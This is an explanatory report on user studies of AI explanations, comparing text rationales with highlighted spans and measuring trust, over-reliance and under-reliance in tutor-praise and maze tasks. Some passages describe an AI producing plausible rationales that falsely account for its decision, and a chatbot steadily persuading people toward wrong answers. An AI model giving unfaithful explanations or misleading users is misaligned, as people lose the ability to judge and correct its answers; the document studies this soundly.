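# Text Rationales versus Highlighted Evidence: Testing How AI Explanations Affect Understanding, Trust and Reliance

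## What is compared and what is measured

An AI system that answers a question about a text can show its answer alone or add something to help the reader judge it, usually a short written explanation, marks on the text, or both. Researchers compare these options in user studies. They give people a task and an AI's answers, vary what comes with the answers, and record what people decide and what they think of the system. They do this because AI answers are sometimes wrong, and an explanation might help people catch the errors or make the errors more convincing. The evidence so far is mixed. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice when they should. They found that the intervention, often an explanation, helped in seven experiments, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six.

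### The formats

Suppose an AI decides whether a short document supports a claim. The full document is "Alder Bridge opened to walkers in May 2019. The council closed it for repairs in March 2021 and reopened it that August." The claim is "Alder Bridge has stayed open since 2019." The AI correctly answers "not supported". A designer could display this answer in several ways.

| Format | What the reader sees |
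|---|---|
| Answer alone | Not supported. |
| Text rationale | Not supported. The council closed the bridge from March to August 2021, so it did not stay open. |
| Highlighted span | Not supported. Alder Bridge opened to walkers in May 2019. The council **closed it for repairs in March 2021** and reopened it that August. |
| Both | The rationale, with the marked document below it. |
| Highlighted spans with a visual indicator | Not supported. The document again, with "opened to walkers in May 2019" in green because it agrees with the claim, and "closed it for repairs in March 2021" in red because it contradicts the claim. |

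A text rationale is a short written statement of why the AI gave its answer. It can contain a step that appears nowhere in the document, such as "so it did not stay open" in this example. A highlighted span is a stretch of text marked in place because it bears on the answer, and the reader has to infer that step from it. The colours in the last row are a visual indicator, a mark added to show something about a span, such as whether it contradicts the claim or how confident the system is about it.

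A highlight can leave out a large step in the reasoning. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) gives a fact-checking example about the Rodney King riots in which the most important single words could be "Rodney", "California" and "USA". Someone who sees only those words highlighted does not learn that the answer depends on matching "the most populous county in the USA" with "Los Angeles County".

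Highlights also mark different things in different studies. Some mark the words in the input that influenced the model's output. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, gave people hotel reviews with an AI's guess about whether each review was fake. For half of the participants, they also coloured the words that had weighed most in the guess, using weights from LIME, a method that fits a simple model around a single prediction. Other highlights mark sentences in a source to direct readers to the evidence, as in the bridge example. These can be useful even if the model never used the marked sentence, because the reader can check the answer against it.

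Highlights can also mark the AI's own output. In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) showed English speakers Spanish machine translations of COVID-19 guidance, with phrases coloured by the severity of the suspected error. The participants knew little Spanish, so they could see where the suspected errors were but could hardly judge them. The study tested four kinds of feedback, including a short written explanation, and only the error highlights did not significantly improve people's decisions. This result cannot be assumed to apply to highlights on text that the reader understands.

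### Faithful and plausible explanations

Sun distinguishes between an explanation's faithfulness, plausibility and utility. An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the AI's answer, plausible if it makes sense to the person reading it, and useful if it helps people do what they set out to do. Suppose the word "repairs" appeared mostly next to unsupported claims in the AI's training documents, and this pattern alone produced its answer about the bridge. The rationale about March and August would still be plausible, but it would be a false account of the AI's decision.

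Many systems produce the answer first and then write the rationale, so the rationale can easily be a justification after the fact. Highlights can have the same problem. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to return the input with tags around the passages that met a standard. The resulting highlights are also generated text, although on screen they look like a measurement of the model's internal workings.

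Researchers can test faithfulness without human participants. For highlights, they delete the marked words and see whether the model's confidence in its answer drops, or keep only the marked words and see whether the answer stays the same. For a text rationale, they insert a word that flips the answer and check whether the new rationale mentions it. Sun treats all such tests as proxies, since nobody can observe a language model's reasoning directly. In her comparison of highlighting methods, paired spans did best on most properties, but their performance on the deletion test traded off against agreement with human annotators' highlights.

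If people in a user study make better decisions with a rationale than without it, the rationale was useful to them, but it may still have been unfaithful to how the model reached its answer.

### Setting up the comparison

The simplest experiment is an A/B test, in which participants are randomly assigned to see one of two versions, such as the answer alone or the answer with highlighted spans. Researchers call each version a condition. Random assignment makes the comparison fair. If the groups are large enough, both will have roughly the same proportions of careful readers, hurried readers and people who dislike computers, so a difference in the results probably comes from the highlights. If participants chose their own version, people who like explanations would be concentrated in one group.

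In a between-subjects design, each person sees only one condition. Schemmer and colleagues used this design, showing 100 people the AI's answer alone and 99 people the answer with coloured words. Ki and colleagues also used it, dividing 73 people among four kinds of feedback, an average of about eighteen per group. People differ a great deal in how they read and how readily they take advice, and in groups this small those differences can easily obscure the effect of the format.

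A within-subjects design avoids this by showing every condition to every participant, so that each person serves as their own comparison. But the order of conditions can then affect the results, because by the last round a participant may be practised or tired, or may have caught the AI in a mistake. Researchers usually counterbalance, varying the order across participants so that each condition comes first, second and so on equally often. Chen and colleagues did this with 95 people, who judged whether tutors had praised students well, with twenty items per condition. Counterbalancing evens out practice and fatigue but does less to correct for what people learn in one condition and carry into the next. For example, a person who has just read twenty rationales may keep reasoning the same way after the rationales disappear.

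Text rationales and highlights can also appear together, and a plain A/B test handles that badly. If "both" beats "answer alone", nobody can tell which of the two did the work. A factorial design varies the two features independently, so that each is tested with and without the other:

| | No highlights | Highlights |
|---|---|---|
| **No rationale** | Answer alone | Answer and highlights |
| **Rationale** | Answer and rationale | Answer, rationale and highlights |

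The study has a 2 x 2 design, meaning that it has two features with two settings each. This design measures the average effect of adding a rationale, the average effect of adding highlights, and the interaction, which is how much the effect of one depends on whether the other is present. For example, suppose people take 6 seconds with the answer alone, 10 with a rationale and 9 with highlights. If the two increases simply added up, people would take 13 seconds with both. If they actually take 10.5, there is an interaction, likely because they read one explanation and skim the other.

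The top left cell, the label-only condition, shows the AI's answer with no explanation. Researchers need this condition to separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of having an AI's answer to copy. They also need a condition with no AI, because otherwise they would blame the AI for many mistakes that people make unaided. In the data from Chen and colleagues, items that were hard for the AI were also hard for people. Among participants who saw no label, trained tutors made the same wrong choice as the AI on 52 percent of the items it got wrong, and the others did so on 54 percent.

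### The outcomes

Tested understanding is what participants can correctly answer or predict about the AI's decisions. For example, a researcher might show them a new document and ask what the AI will answer. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the US defence research agency DARPA, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) identified prediction tasks like this, followed by interviews, as a promising way to study people's mental picture of an AI. Felt understanding is how well participants think they understand, and it does not necessarily rise or fall with tested understanding.

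Perceived trust is how much people say they trust the system. Both perceived trust and mental effort are usually measured with rating scales. Decision time is recorded directly but is hard to interpret alone, since a slow answer can mean careful checking or just more to read. Accuracy is the share of final decisions that are right. A stricter standard is whether the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

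Reliance is what people do with the AI's answer. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish this behaviour from trust, which is an attitude, and say that either can occur without the other. A customer may distrust a bank's adviser and still decide that following the advice is the best option.

How much people say they trust an AI can differ widely from how much they rely on it, so a trust questionnaire is a poor substitute for watching what they do. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a series of reasoning questions with a chatbot. In one experiment, participants rated a chatbot that had argued for the wrong answer in every earlier conversation at 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but still went along with it on 61 percent of the final questions. People grew wary when the researchers revealed the correct answer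 after each conversation. A chatbot with a bad record then persuaded them only 21 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for one with a good record.

### Counting reliance

Two common measures need only the final decisions. Over-reliance is accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right:

over-reliance = wrong AI answers that people accept ÷ all wrong AI answers

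under-reliance = right AI answers that people reject ÷ all right AI answers

In a hypothetical example, people make 100 decisions about whether a document supports a claim. For each decision, they answer on their own, see the AI's answer, and then give a final answer.

| AI's answer | First answer | Final answer | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 60 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 12 |
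| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 8 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 6 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 |

People end up with the AI's answer in 14 of the 20 cases where it is wrong, so over-reliance is 70 percent. They reject its answer in 8 of the 80 cases where it is right, so under-reliance is 10 percent. Final accuracy is 78 percent, which is above the 70 percent people managed on their own but below the 80 percent they would have reached by copying the AI every time.

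A simpler statistic is the agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the AI's answer. Here it is 86 percent, but this is a poor guide to accuracy. With an AI that is right on 80 cases out of 100, the same agreement rate is compatible with any accuracy from 66 percent (people accept all 20 wrong answers and reject 14 right ones) to 94 percent (they accept all 80 right answers and only 6 wrong ones). The switch fraction, which He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) define in *Knowing About Knowing* as the share of initial disagreements in which people switch to the AI's answer, has the same flaw. Here it is 16 out of 30, which combines 12 good changes of mind with 4 bad ones. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI, and treats telling good advice from bad as a separate ability.

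Even a measure that takes correctness into account can mislead if it reduces everything to one number. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a 2 x 2 experiment that crossed explanations with two ways of presenting the advice. Adding explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one presentation and 3.8 with the other. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7 percent) as without them (40.0 percent), and the effect of explanations on how often people followed the AI did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. When an AI is right more often than not, anything that makes people follow it more often will improve such a score.

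There is a subtler problem with the 70 percent in the worked example. In 10 of those 14 cases the person had already chosen the wrong answer before the AI's answer appeared. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, make the general point that one answer given with the AI's help cannot separate reliance from what the person would have done anyway. This is why Schemmer and colleagues ask for an answer before the advice and another after it, and count only the cases in which the first answer and the AI's answer differ. They propose two ratios:

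relative AI reliance = cases in which people start wrong and switch to the AI's right answer ÷ all cases in which they start wrong and the AI is right

relative self-reliance = cases in which people start right and keep their answer against the AI's wrong one ÷ all cases in which they start right and the AI is wrong

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. In the table, the first is 12 out of 20 and the second is 6 out of 10, so both are 60 percent. People gave up a right answer after seeing the AI's advice in 4 cases out of 10, which is still bad but well below the earlier 70 percent.

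In the hotel-review experiment, colouring the influential words raised relative AI reliance from 29.6 to 38.9 percent, a difference right at the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.05). Relative self-reliance fell from 71.9 to 69.5 percent, which could easily be chance. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that the highlights helped people accept good advice and did not simply make them more compliant. That is a fair reading, but the results would also fit a small increase in following the AI whether or not it was right. Average trust was almost the same in the two groups, 4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have shown the change in reliance.

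Studies in this literature use the same terms differently, and a percentage means little unless the reader knows what it is a percentage of. Raees and Papangelis's formula for over-reliance counts only right answers changed to wrong ones because of the AI, and divides by all cases of initial disagreement. On the invented counts, that gives 4 out of 30, or 13 percent, compared with 70 percent under the definition above. Their formula for under-reliance gives 27 percent instead of 10.

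The two-step measure has two weaknesses. It excludes cases in which the person and the AI start with the same wrong answer, because nobody can tell in those cases who is relying on whom. Yet a highlight could help there if a reader who had agreed with the AI looks at the marked sentence and sees that both were wrong. Asking for a first answer may also change the behaviour being studied. Someone who has already read the document and chosen "supported" is in a different position from someone who sees the AI's verdict first, as people often do outside a laboratory. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used answers before and after advice, so most of this evidence describes people who had already decided once. The alternative, which Chen and colleagues used, is a separate condition with no AI. It lets people see the AI's answer without first giving their own, but it shows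 the AI's influence only as a difference between averages, so researchers can't tell which decisions the AI changed.

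## Judging tutors' praise: text, highlights, both or neither

Chen and colleagues tested text rationales and highlighted spans, separately and together, against a bare AI answer. They also had people do the task without AI, which gives a rough estimate of how many mistakes people would have made anyway. Rationales led people to follow the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Highlights had no significant effect in either case, but the experiment was a weak test of them. They posted the paper in September 2025 and revised it in January 2026 for a learning analytics conference. The revised abstract reports the same findings, and the detailed numbers below are from the 2025 version.

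### The experiment

The material came from a tutor-training system in which tutors wrote praise for a student who had just solved a maths problem. The researchers used guidelines under which effective praise is sincere and specific, and credits effort rather than talent. Praise like "You kept checking your steps until you found the mistake" would therefore count as effective, but "Good job" would not. Two senior tutors labelled 216 responses as effective or not and agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.76 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A learning scientist settled their disagreements, which left 155 responses labelled effective and 61 labelled ineffective.

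GPT-4 then judged the same responses, and for each one it produced a label, a text rationale and highlights.

The 95 participants were 47 trained tutors (average age 22) and 48 users of Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies (average age 39). All of them first took a short lesson on effective praise. They then judged whether responses were effective in five rounds of twenty, one for each interface: no AI, the AI's label alone, the label with a rationale, the label with highlights, and the label with both. In every round, 13 of the 20 responses were effective, and the researchers chose the items so that the AI was right on 16. Copying the AI every time would therefore have earned a score of 80 percent, and calling every response effective would have earned 65 percent.

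The percentages in this table combine the two groups, weighted by their size:

| Interface | Wrong when the AI is wrong | Wrong when the AI is right | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 52.6 | 23.7 | 70.5 |
| Label only | 70.8 | 17.0 | 72.3 |
| Label and rationale | 77.4 | 13.5 | 73.7 |
| Label and highlights | 72.4 | 15.0 | 73.5 |
| Label and both | 77.9 | 12.1 | 74.9 |

Each item has only two possible answers, so anyone who gets an item wrong when the AI is also wrong has given the AI's answer. In the four rows with an AI, the first column of numbers therefore shows over-reliance and the second shows under-reliance.

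Adding a rationale raised over-reliance by about 6 percentage points on average (F(1,94) = 8.81, p = .004) and lowered under-reliance by about 3 (F(1,94) = 8.71, p = .004). Adding highlights raised over-reliance by about 1 point (p = .482) and lowered under-reliance by nearly 2 (p = .134), but neither change was significant. Rationales and highlights showed no sign of an interaction on either measure, so a rationale had about the same effect with or without highlights.

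Neither format changed accuracy significantly. Rationales clearly changed what people did, but this helped on some items and hurt on others. In a round of twenty, the average person with rationales got about half an item more right among the 16 that the AI got right, and about a quarter of an item fewer right among the 4 that it got wrong. The net gain is tiny, and if people kept following the AI at these rates, rationales would start to lower accuracy once the AI was right on less than about 66 percent of items.

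People also took longer with explanations, spending about 10 to 13 seconds on an item with any kind of explanation and 6 to 7 seconds with the label alone. Over twenty items, a rationale added roughly a minute and a half. Highlights took at least as long as rationales, although they add no words to read. The two together took barely longer than either alone, which Chen (2026), the study's first author, interprets in *When and How Does LLM Support Help Learning?* as people using one in place of the other. The researchers removed extreme values because some participants had disconnected or left partway through. Judging by the reported F(1,57), only 58 of the 95 participants remained in the analysis of times.

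Even with both explanations, people scored about 75 percent. The AI they saw was right 80 percent of the time, so they would have done better by copying it. Chen gives the AI's accuracy as 88 percent, but that is GPT-4's score on the full set of responses.

### How many of the mistakes came from the AI

With the label alone, over-reliance was 71 percent, meaning that people agreed with the AI on 71 percent of the items it got wrong. This overstates how often the AI misled them, because people with no AI got about 53 percent of such items wrong.

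Only the excess over that rate can be put down to the AI:

excess = over-reliance − share of the same kind of items that people get wrong with no AI

For the label alone the excess is 18 points. It is 20 with highlights, 25 with a rationale and 25 with both.

Without the AI, people got about 47 percent of these items right, and those are the only answers that a wrong label could turn into mistakes. The label alone lowered their accuracy by 18 points, a loss of 38 percent of the answers they would otherwise have got right. With a rationale, the loss was 52 percent. Both figures are net, so if a wrong label made a few people think harder and correct a mistake of their own, the AI misled more people than the figures suggest.

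The correction subtracts the same baseline from every row, so it doesn't change the difference between formats, but it makes that difference look larger. A rise from 71 to 77 percent seems minor, while a rise from 18 to 25 points means the rationale increased the harm done by wrong answers by more than a third.

Many studies leave this correction out. By Raees and Papangelis's count, 10 of their 22 experiments view reliance in a way that doesn't include it. Even when a study has a baseline, it can be unreliable. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) noticed that repeated contact with a disease-screening AI could influence the answers people gave before they saw its advice on a case.

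Whether that happened here depends on when people did the round with no AI, which the paper doesn't make clear. It describes five interfaces but says that each participant got a random ordering of "the four conditions". If all five rounds rotated, then most people judged without the AI only after seeing its labels in an earlier round, and may have picked up its standards. If only the four AI interfaces rotated and the round without AI always came first, the baseline also reflects a lack of practice. The number of conditions is also inconsistent in the test that compares over-reliance across all of them. Its reported statistics, F(5,570), fit six conditions and 576 scores, whereas five interfaces and 95 people give 475. An 18-point gap is too large to be caused by a slip like this, but its exact size is less certain than the reported decimals imply. The comparisons among the four AI interfaces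 do not depend on the baseline.

### Which errors the AI made

Each participant saw only four AI errors per interface, so a person's over-reliance score in a round could only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent. Averaging over 95 people smooths this out, but it doesn't correct the imbalance in the types of error. Three of the four were false negatives, in which the AI called effective praise ineffective, and one was a false positive.

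Chen and colleagues say that they wanted to reflect the real data, but the mix of errors in their experiment did not match GPT-4's. The precision and recall they report imply that GPT-4 made about 18 false positives and 7 false negatives on the 216 responses. In the experiment, 3 of the 9 "not effective" labels in each round were wrong, compared with about 1 in 7 of GPT-4's own. Participants therefore mostly needed to catch an AI that was too strict, whereas in the real situation they would mostly need to catch one that was too generous. It is also unclear where the experiment's errors came from. Four rounds with an AI require 12 false negatives per person, but GPT-4 seems to have made only 7. The paper does not explain this, though participants may have judged some responses more than once.

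The mix of errors matters most for the highlights. GPT-4 marked only the passages that it thought met the standard, so when it wrongly judged a response not effective, it may have had little or nothing to mark. The participant would then have seen a label and a plain response, much as in the label-only round. A rationale could still give a reason for the wrong label, for instance that the tutor never mentioned the student's effort. Three of the four errors in each round were wrong "not effective" labels, so the highlights for them may have been nearly blank and unlikely to persuade anyone. The result might have been quite different if GPT-4 had marked the faults in a response, or had mostly erred by being too generous.

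Chen and colleagues also made the AI's first five suggestions in every round correct, so that participants wouldn't lose confidence in it. All four errors fell among the last 15 items, where the AI was right only 73 percent of the time. Von Felten and colleagues cite earlier work in which a good first impression of an AI increased over-reliance, so over-reliance in this study is probably higher than it would be with errors scattered at random. This applies to all four AI interfaces, so it may not distort the comparison between them much. But it could favour whichever format benefits most from early trust, and there is no way to tell from this study.

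### "No significant effect" and "no effect"

Chen and colleagues conclude that highlighting does not have a notable impact on over-reliance. Their evidence is a p-value of .482, which means that if highlights made no difference, about 48 percent of such studies would still find a gap at least as large as the one observed. The data are compatible with no effect, but they may also be compatible with an effect that a designer would care about, and the p-value alone does not show how large the effect could be.

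The published numbers allow a rough answer. In a comparison like this one, the square root of F is the observed difference divided by its standard error, the typical size of the chance error in that difference. For highlights and over-reliance, the square root of F is 0.7 (F is 0.49) and the observed difference is about 1.1 points, so the standard error is about 1.5 points. A 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, so it runs from 2 points less over-reliance to 4 points more. For rationales, the same calculation gives a range from 2 to 10 points more.

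The study therefore makes a large effect of these highlights unlikely, but a rise of 4 points, two thirds of the estimated effect of rationales, remains possible. The interval covers only chance variation, and it does not apply to highlights that had something to show when the AI was wrong. To show that highlights are harmless, researchers would need an equivalence test, which means deciding in advance how much extra over-reliance is acceptable and then ruling out anything larger.

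*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* handles a similar result more carefully. It gives an interval for the effect of explanations on overriding wrong advice: they could have lowered the odds of an override by 31 percent or raised them by 20 percent. It also states the smallest difference in overall accuracy that the design could reliably detect, and treats anything smaller as a bound on the effect, "not as evidence of absence".

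A second easy mistake is to conclude that rationales had a larger effect than highlights because only the effect of rationales was significant. The statistician Andrew Gelman warned against this inference in *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”* (2005), noting that the difference between two such results may itself be well within chance. He later gave a numerical example in *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019). One experiment gets p = .2, which nearly everyone would dismiss, and an identical one gets p = .005, which many would call very strong evidence. Their results are only about 1.5 standard errors apart, which is unremarkable because each result has its own error.

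The under-reliance results look much like Gelman's example, with p = .004 for rationales and p = .134 for highlights. Under-reliance was 13.5 percent with rationales and 15.0 percent with highlights. If the two effects vary independently across people, that 1.5-point gap is about as large as its standard error, so the data give little reason to think the formats differ. The gap for over-reliance is 5 points, which the same rough calculation puts at the edge of significance. Chen and colleagues report neither comparison. Their data give fairly good support for the claim that rationales increase over-reliance, but only weak support for the claim that rationales increase it more than highlights do.

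Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found less over-reliance with highlights than with written explanations on a different task. They had predicted this because highlights are easier to check. Ease of checking doesn't obviously explain the results of the praise study, where people spent at least as long on the highlights as on the rationales.

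### Tutors and Prolific workers

Across the four AI interfaces, the tutors followed the AI on an average of 82 percent of the items it got right and 70 percent of those it got wrong. The Prolific workers followed it on 89 and 80 percent. Because the AI was usually right, the workers scored higher by following it more often, with 74.7 percent correct across all five rounds compared with 71.2 percent for the tutors (p = .024). If both groups kept following the AI at these rates, the tutors would do better once it was right on less than about 58 percent of items.

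Chen calls this a paradox of expertise and suggests that experts draw on deep knowledge of their field when they override the AI. That may be so, but the tutors, though experts by training and job, showed no sign of knowing more than the Prolific workers on this task. Without AI, the tutors scored 69.6 percent and the workers 71.4 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. The tutors were 17 years younger on average, and the researchers recruited both groups by convenience, so age or motivation could explain the tutors' overrides just as well.

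Expertise is a moderator if it changes the size of the effect that the AI or its explanations have. Showing this requires a test of the interaction between group and interface, which Chen and colleagues ran for accuracy. Having an AI raised scores by about 2 points for tutors and about 4 for Prolific workers, but the difference between those gains was not significant (p = .341). Chen's summary gives p = .021 for novices outperforming experts when AI was present, but in the original paper that figure is for the difference between the groups over all rounds, including the one without AI.

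Chen and colleagues compared the two groups' reliance separately under each interface. The Prolific workers over-relied significantly more than the experts with the label alone, with highlights and with both explanations, but not with the rationale alone, where the rates were 80 and 75 percent. This doesn't show that rationales narrow the gap in over-reliance between novices and experts. Concluding that they do would again be the mistake Gelman described, of assuming that a significant result and a non-significant one differ significantly from each other. Nobody has reported a test of whether the gap itself differs between interfaces.

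Over-reliance was about 4 points higher with highlights among Prolific workers and about 2 points lower among tutors. The difference between the groups is near the usual threshold for significance, according to a rough calculation from the published figures. This is too uncertain to support a conclusion, but the small average effect of highlights could combine a harmful effect on Prolific workers with a mildly helpful one on tutors.

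A better way to study expertise is to compare people by their measured performance on the task, as Casolin and colleagues did in their experiment on explanation styles. High-ability participants were somewhat better at switching to correct advice when the explanation included examples than when it only listed influential features. The researchers describe this improvement as weak, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 1.6 to 28.6 percent, and they did not find it among low-ability participants.

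## Solving mazes: the cost of checking an explanation

Neither format in the praise study made people better at catching the AI's mistakes. Vasconcelos et al. argue that explanations often fail because checking them takes almost as much effort as doing the task. They suggest that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they stand to gain, and accept the answer when checking isn't worth it. In their five maze experiments, published in 2023, people over-relied on the AI much less when it highlighted the path than when it listed directions in writing. However, a maze is unusually easy to check once the path is drawn.

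### The cost-benefit account

Researchers have often explained over-reliance as a bias. People may anchor on the AI's answer, or take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. Vasconcelos et al. treat it as a choice, though not necessarily a conscious one. A person can either engage with the task, by doing it alone or checking the AI's answer, or accept the answer without checking it. Accepting takes almost no effort but gives a wrong result whenever the AI is wrong.

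Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, put a similar idea into a formula. In their model, working out the answer is worthwhile only if:

(own chance of being right − AI's chance of being right) × (reward for a right answer + penalty for a wrong one) > cost of the effort

Suppose the AI is right 80 percent of the time, a careful person is right 95 percent of the time, and mistakes carry no penalty. If a right answer pays 1 cent, working carefully earns an average of 0.15 cents more per maze than accepting the AI's answer, and few people would solve a large maze for that. If a right answer pays 50 cents, the difference is 7.5 cents. Someone who accepts the AI's answer for 1 cent may be acting rationally, even if they know they could do better.

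An explanation changes this calculation if it makes a wrong answer cheaper to spot. That leads to three predictions:

- Explanations should reduce over-reliance more on hard tasks. A small maze takes little effort to solve anyway, so a highlighted path saves little, but in a large maze it saves a lot.
- Explanations that are easier to check should reduce over-reliance more.
- Over-reliance should fall when right answers pay more.

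### The task

Participants saw a maze and had to say which of four exits it led to. The mazes were 10 by 10 squares (easy), 25 by 25 (medium) or 50 by 50 (hard). The researchers set a simulated AI to be right on exactly 80 percent of the mazes, close to the 83.5 percent that people solved alone in pilot studies. Participants would have had good reason to always copy an AI that was much better than people, or to always ignore one that was much worse.

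Some participants saw only the AI's answer. Others also saw its path, either highlighted on the maze or written beside it as a list of directions such as "left, left, up, right". When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

Over-reliance is easier to measure with four exits than with two. Someone who guesses at random will match a wrong AI half the time with two options, but only a quarter of the time with four. People's own mistakes also inflate the figure less, because two of the three wrong exits differ from the AI's. Apart from a few practice mazes, the maze studies have no condition without AI, so they don't show exactly how much of the measured over-reliance would have occurred without it. The amount should be far smaller than in the praise study.

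Participants first practised with the AI and learned after each maze whether their answer was right, so those who saw highlighted paths had a chance to discover that a wrong path crosses a wall. They got no feedback in the main phase. In pilot studies, small changes to the interface, including a progress bar, a name for the AI and a statement of its accuracy, affected the results. Vasconcelos et al. chose the most neutral version of each.

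### Highlighted paths in small and large mazes

Study 1 compared the answer alone with the answer plus a highlighted path, with 170 people in each condition. In each condition, half the people did easy and medium mazes and the other half did hard ones.

The estimates in the paper are hard to interpret because its tables don't state their scale. *When Do XAI Methods Work?* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), an earlier workshop paper on the same experiment, states in its appendix that the models use a logistic link. (XAI is short for explainable AI.) The estimates are therefore differences in log-odds. The odds of accepting a wrong answer are the chance of accepting it divided by the chance of rejecting it, and log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A difference of 1.74 means the odds are 5.7 times as high in one condition as in the other.

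The workshop paper also gives the starting values needed to convert the estimates to percentages. The converted percentages below are for a typical participant and maze, so they will differ somewhat from the raw averages.

| Maze | Over-reliance, answer alone | Over-reliance, highlighted path | Difference in log-odds (95 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
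| Medium | 20% | 9% | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
| Hard | 67% | 27% | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |

In hard mazes, the highlighted path cut over-reliance by more than half, and an exploratory analysis found that it also raised accuracy. In easy mazes it made no difference, as predicted, but there was almost no over-reliance to reduce. The researchers had kept an easy maze only if all six of their testers solved it unaided. The easy-maze result is weaker support for the prediction than it seems, because nearly any theory would predict that an explanation won't help people who already get everything right.

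Vasconcelos et al. also predicted that highlighted paths would reduce over-reliance in medium mazes. They did not find a clear reduction, and suggest that these mazes were not hard enough. But the estimated fall is from 20 to 9 percent, with a wide interval, so the highlights may well have helped there too. Study 1 shows that highlighted paths reduce over-reliance in hard mazes. However, the difference between the medium and hard effects is about as large as its standard error, so there is little evidence that the highlights reduce the odds of over-reliance more in hard mazes than in medium ones.

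### Highlighted paths and written directions

Study 2 compared the highlighted path with written directions, again with 170 people in each condition. The difference in over-reliance between the highlight and the directions was −1.63 on the log-odds scale in both medium mazes (95 percent interval −2.78 to −0.56) and hard mazes (−2.57 to −0.69), so the odds of accepting a wrong answer were about a fifth as high with the highlight. If over-reliance in hard mazes was 27 percent with the highlight, it was about 65 percent with the directions, practically the same as with no explanation. To use the directions, people had to trace them through the maze one step at a time, which is much of the work of solving it.

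The comparison has a design fault because participants were not randomly assigned to a format. The researchers recruited only the directions group for Study 2 and compared it with the 170 people in the highlight group from Study 1. The two groups could therefore differ in ways unrelated to the explanations. People who sign up on Prolific in one week may be more careful or more experienced than those who sign up in another. The second group also excluded anyone who had taken part in the first, so if the keenest workers tended to join early, fewer of them were left.

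A difference between the groups is unlikely to account for the whole result, since it would have to make the odds of over-reliance five times as high. Study 4 tested the highlighted path against the answer alone in 114 new participants, and the difference was even larger (2.47, with an interval from 1.72 to 3.36). But that study had no written directions, so the size of the gap between the two formats remains uncertain. The researchers could have avoided the problem by recruiting new people for both formats and assigning them at random. Even a small new highlight group would have helped, because comparing it with the old one could have shown whether the participants had changed.

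In Study 5, the same people did see both formats, but the researchers measured how much they valued each explanation. Studies usually ask participants to rate their effort, but this one measured what they would pay to reduce it. After trying both formats on medium mazes, 38 people repeatedly chose between solving a maze with only the AI's answer for 100 credits (10 cents) and solving it with an explanation for less. The price of the explanation rose or fell with each choice until it settled near the point where the person had no preference. On average, people gave up about 25 credits for the highlighted path and 7 for the directions. This supports the idea that the highlight saved more effort, although people might pay to save effort without using the explanation to look for mistakes.

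### Marking the illegal step

Study 3 used only hard mazes and made the AI's mistakes even more obvious. In one version, the highlighted path stopped where it hit a wall, and in another, it continued in blue after crossing the wall. Over-reliance was 0 percent in the blue version.

Only 15 people saw the blue mark and 16 saw the path that stopped. The researchers added these 31 people to 255 from the earlier studies, so this comparison has the same fault as Study 2. It was also exploratory, with no preregistered hypotheses. None of the 15 people who saw the blue mark accepted a wrong answer, but that result is compatible with as many as 18 percent of people sometimes doing so.

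The blue mark is also more than an explanation, because it reveals that the answer is wrong. A system that could detect an illegal step in its own path could discard the path and look for another. The result shows that people reject an answer when they have a reliable signal that it is wrong, but a designer would first have to build a way to produce that signal.

### Paying people to check

In Study 4, each participant did half of the mazes for a bonus of 1 cent per right answer and the other half for 50 cents. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were about 2.5 times as high at the lower rate (log-odds difference 0.93, interval 0.41 to 1.46). This fits the third prediction. But everyone experienced both rates, so the contrast was hard to miss, and the higher rate was generous for a study that paid $4 for 20 minutes. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*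 (2023), Vasconcelos describes the bonus as a stand-in for other benefits, such as making a task more interesting.

Other experiments have found that pay helps less. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about small visual details in films, on which the AI's advice was nearly always wrong. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. When the advice appeared automatically, the money raised the share of right answers from 7 to 14 percent. People with no AI got 27 percent right, with or without money at stake. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found that payment for each item, combined with feedback, did not stop a faulty AI from making people less accurate.

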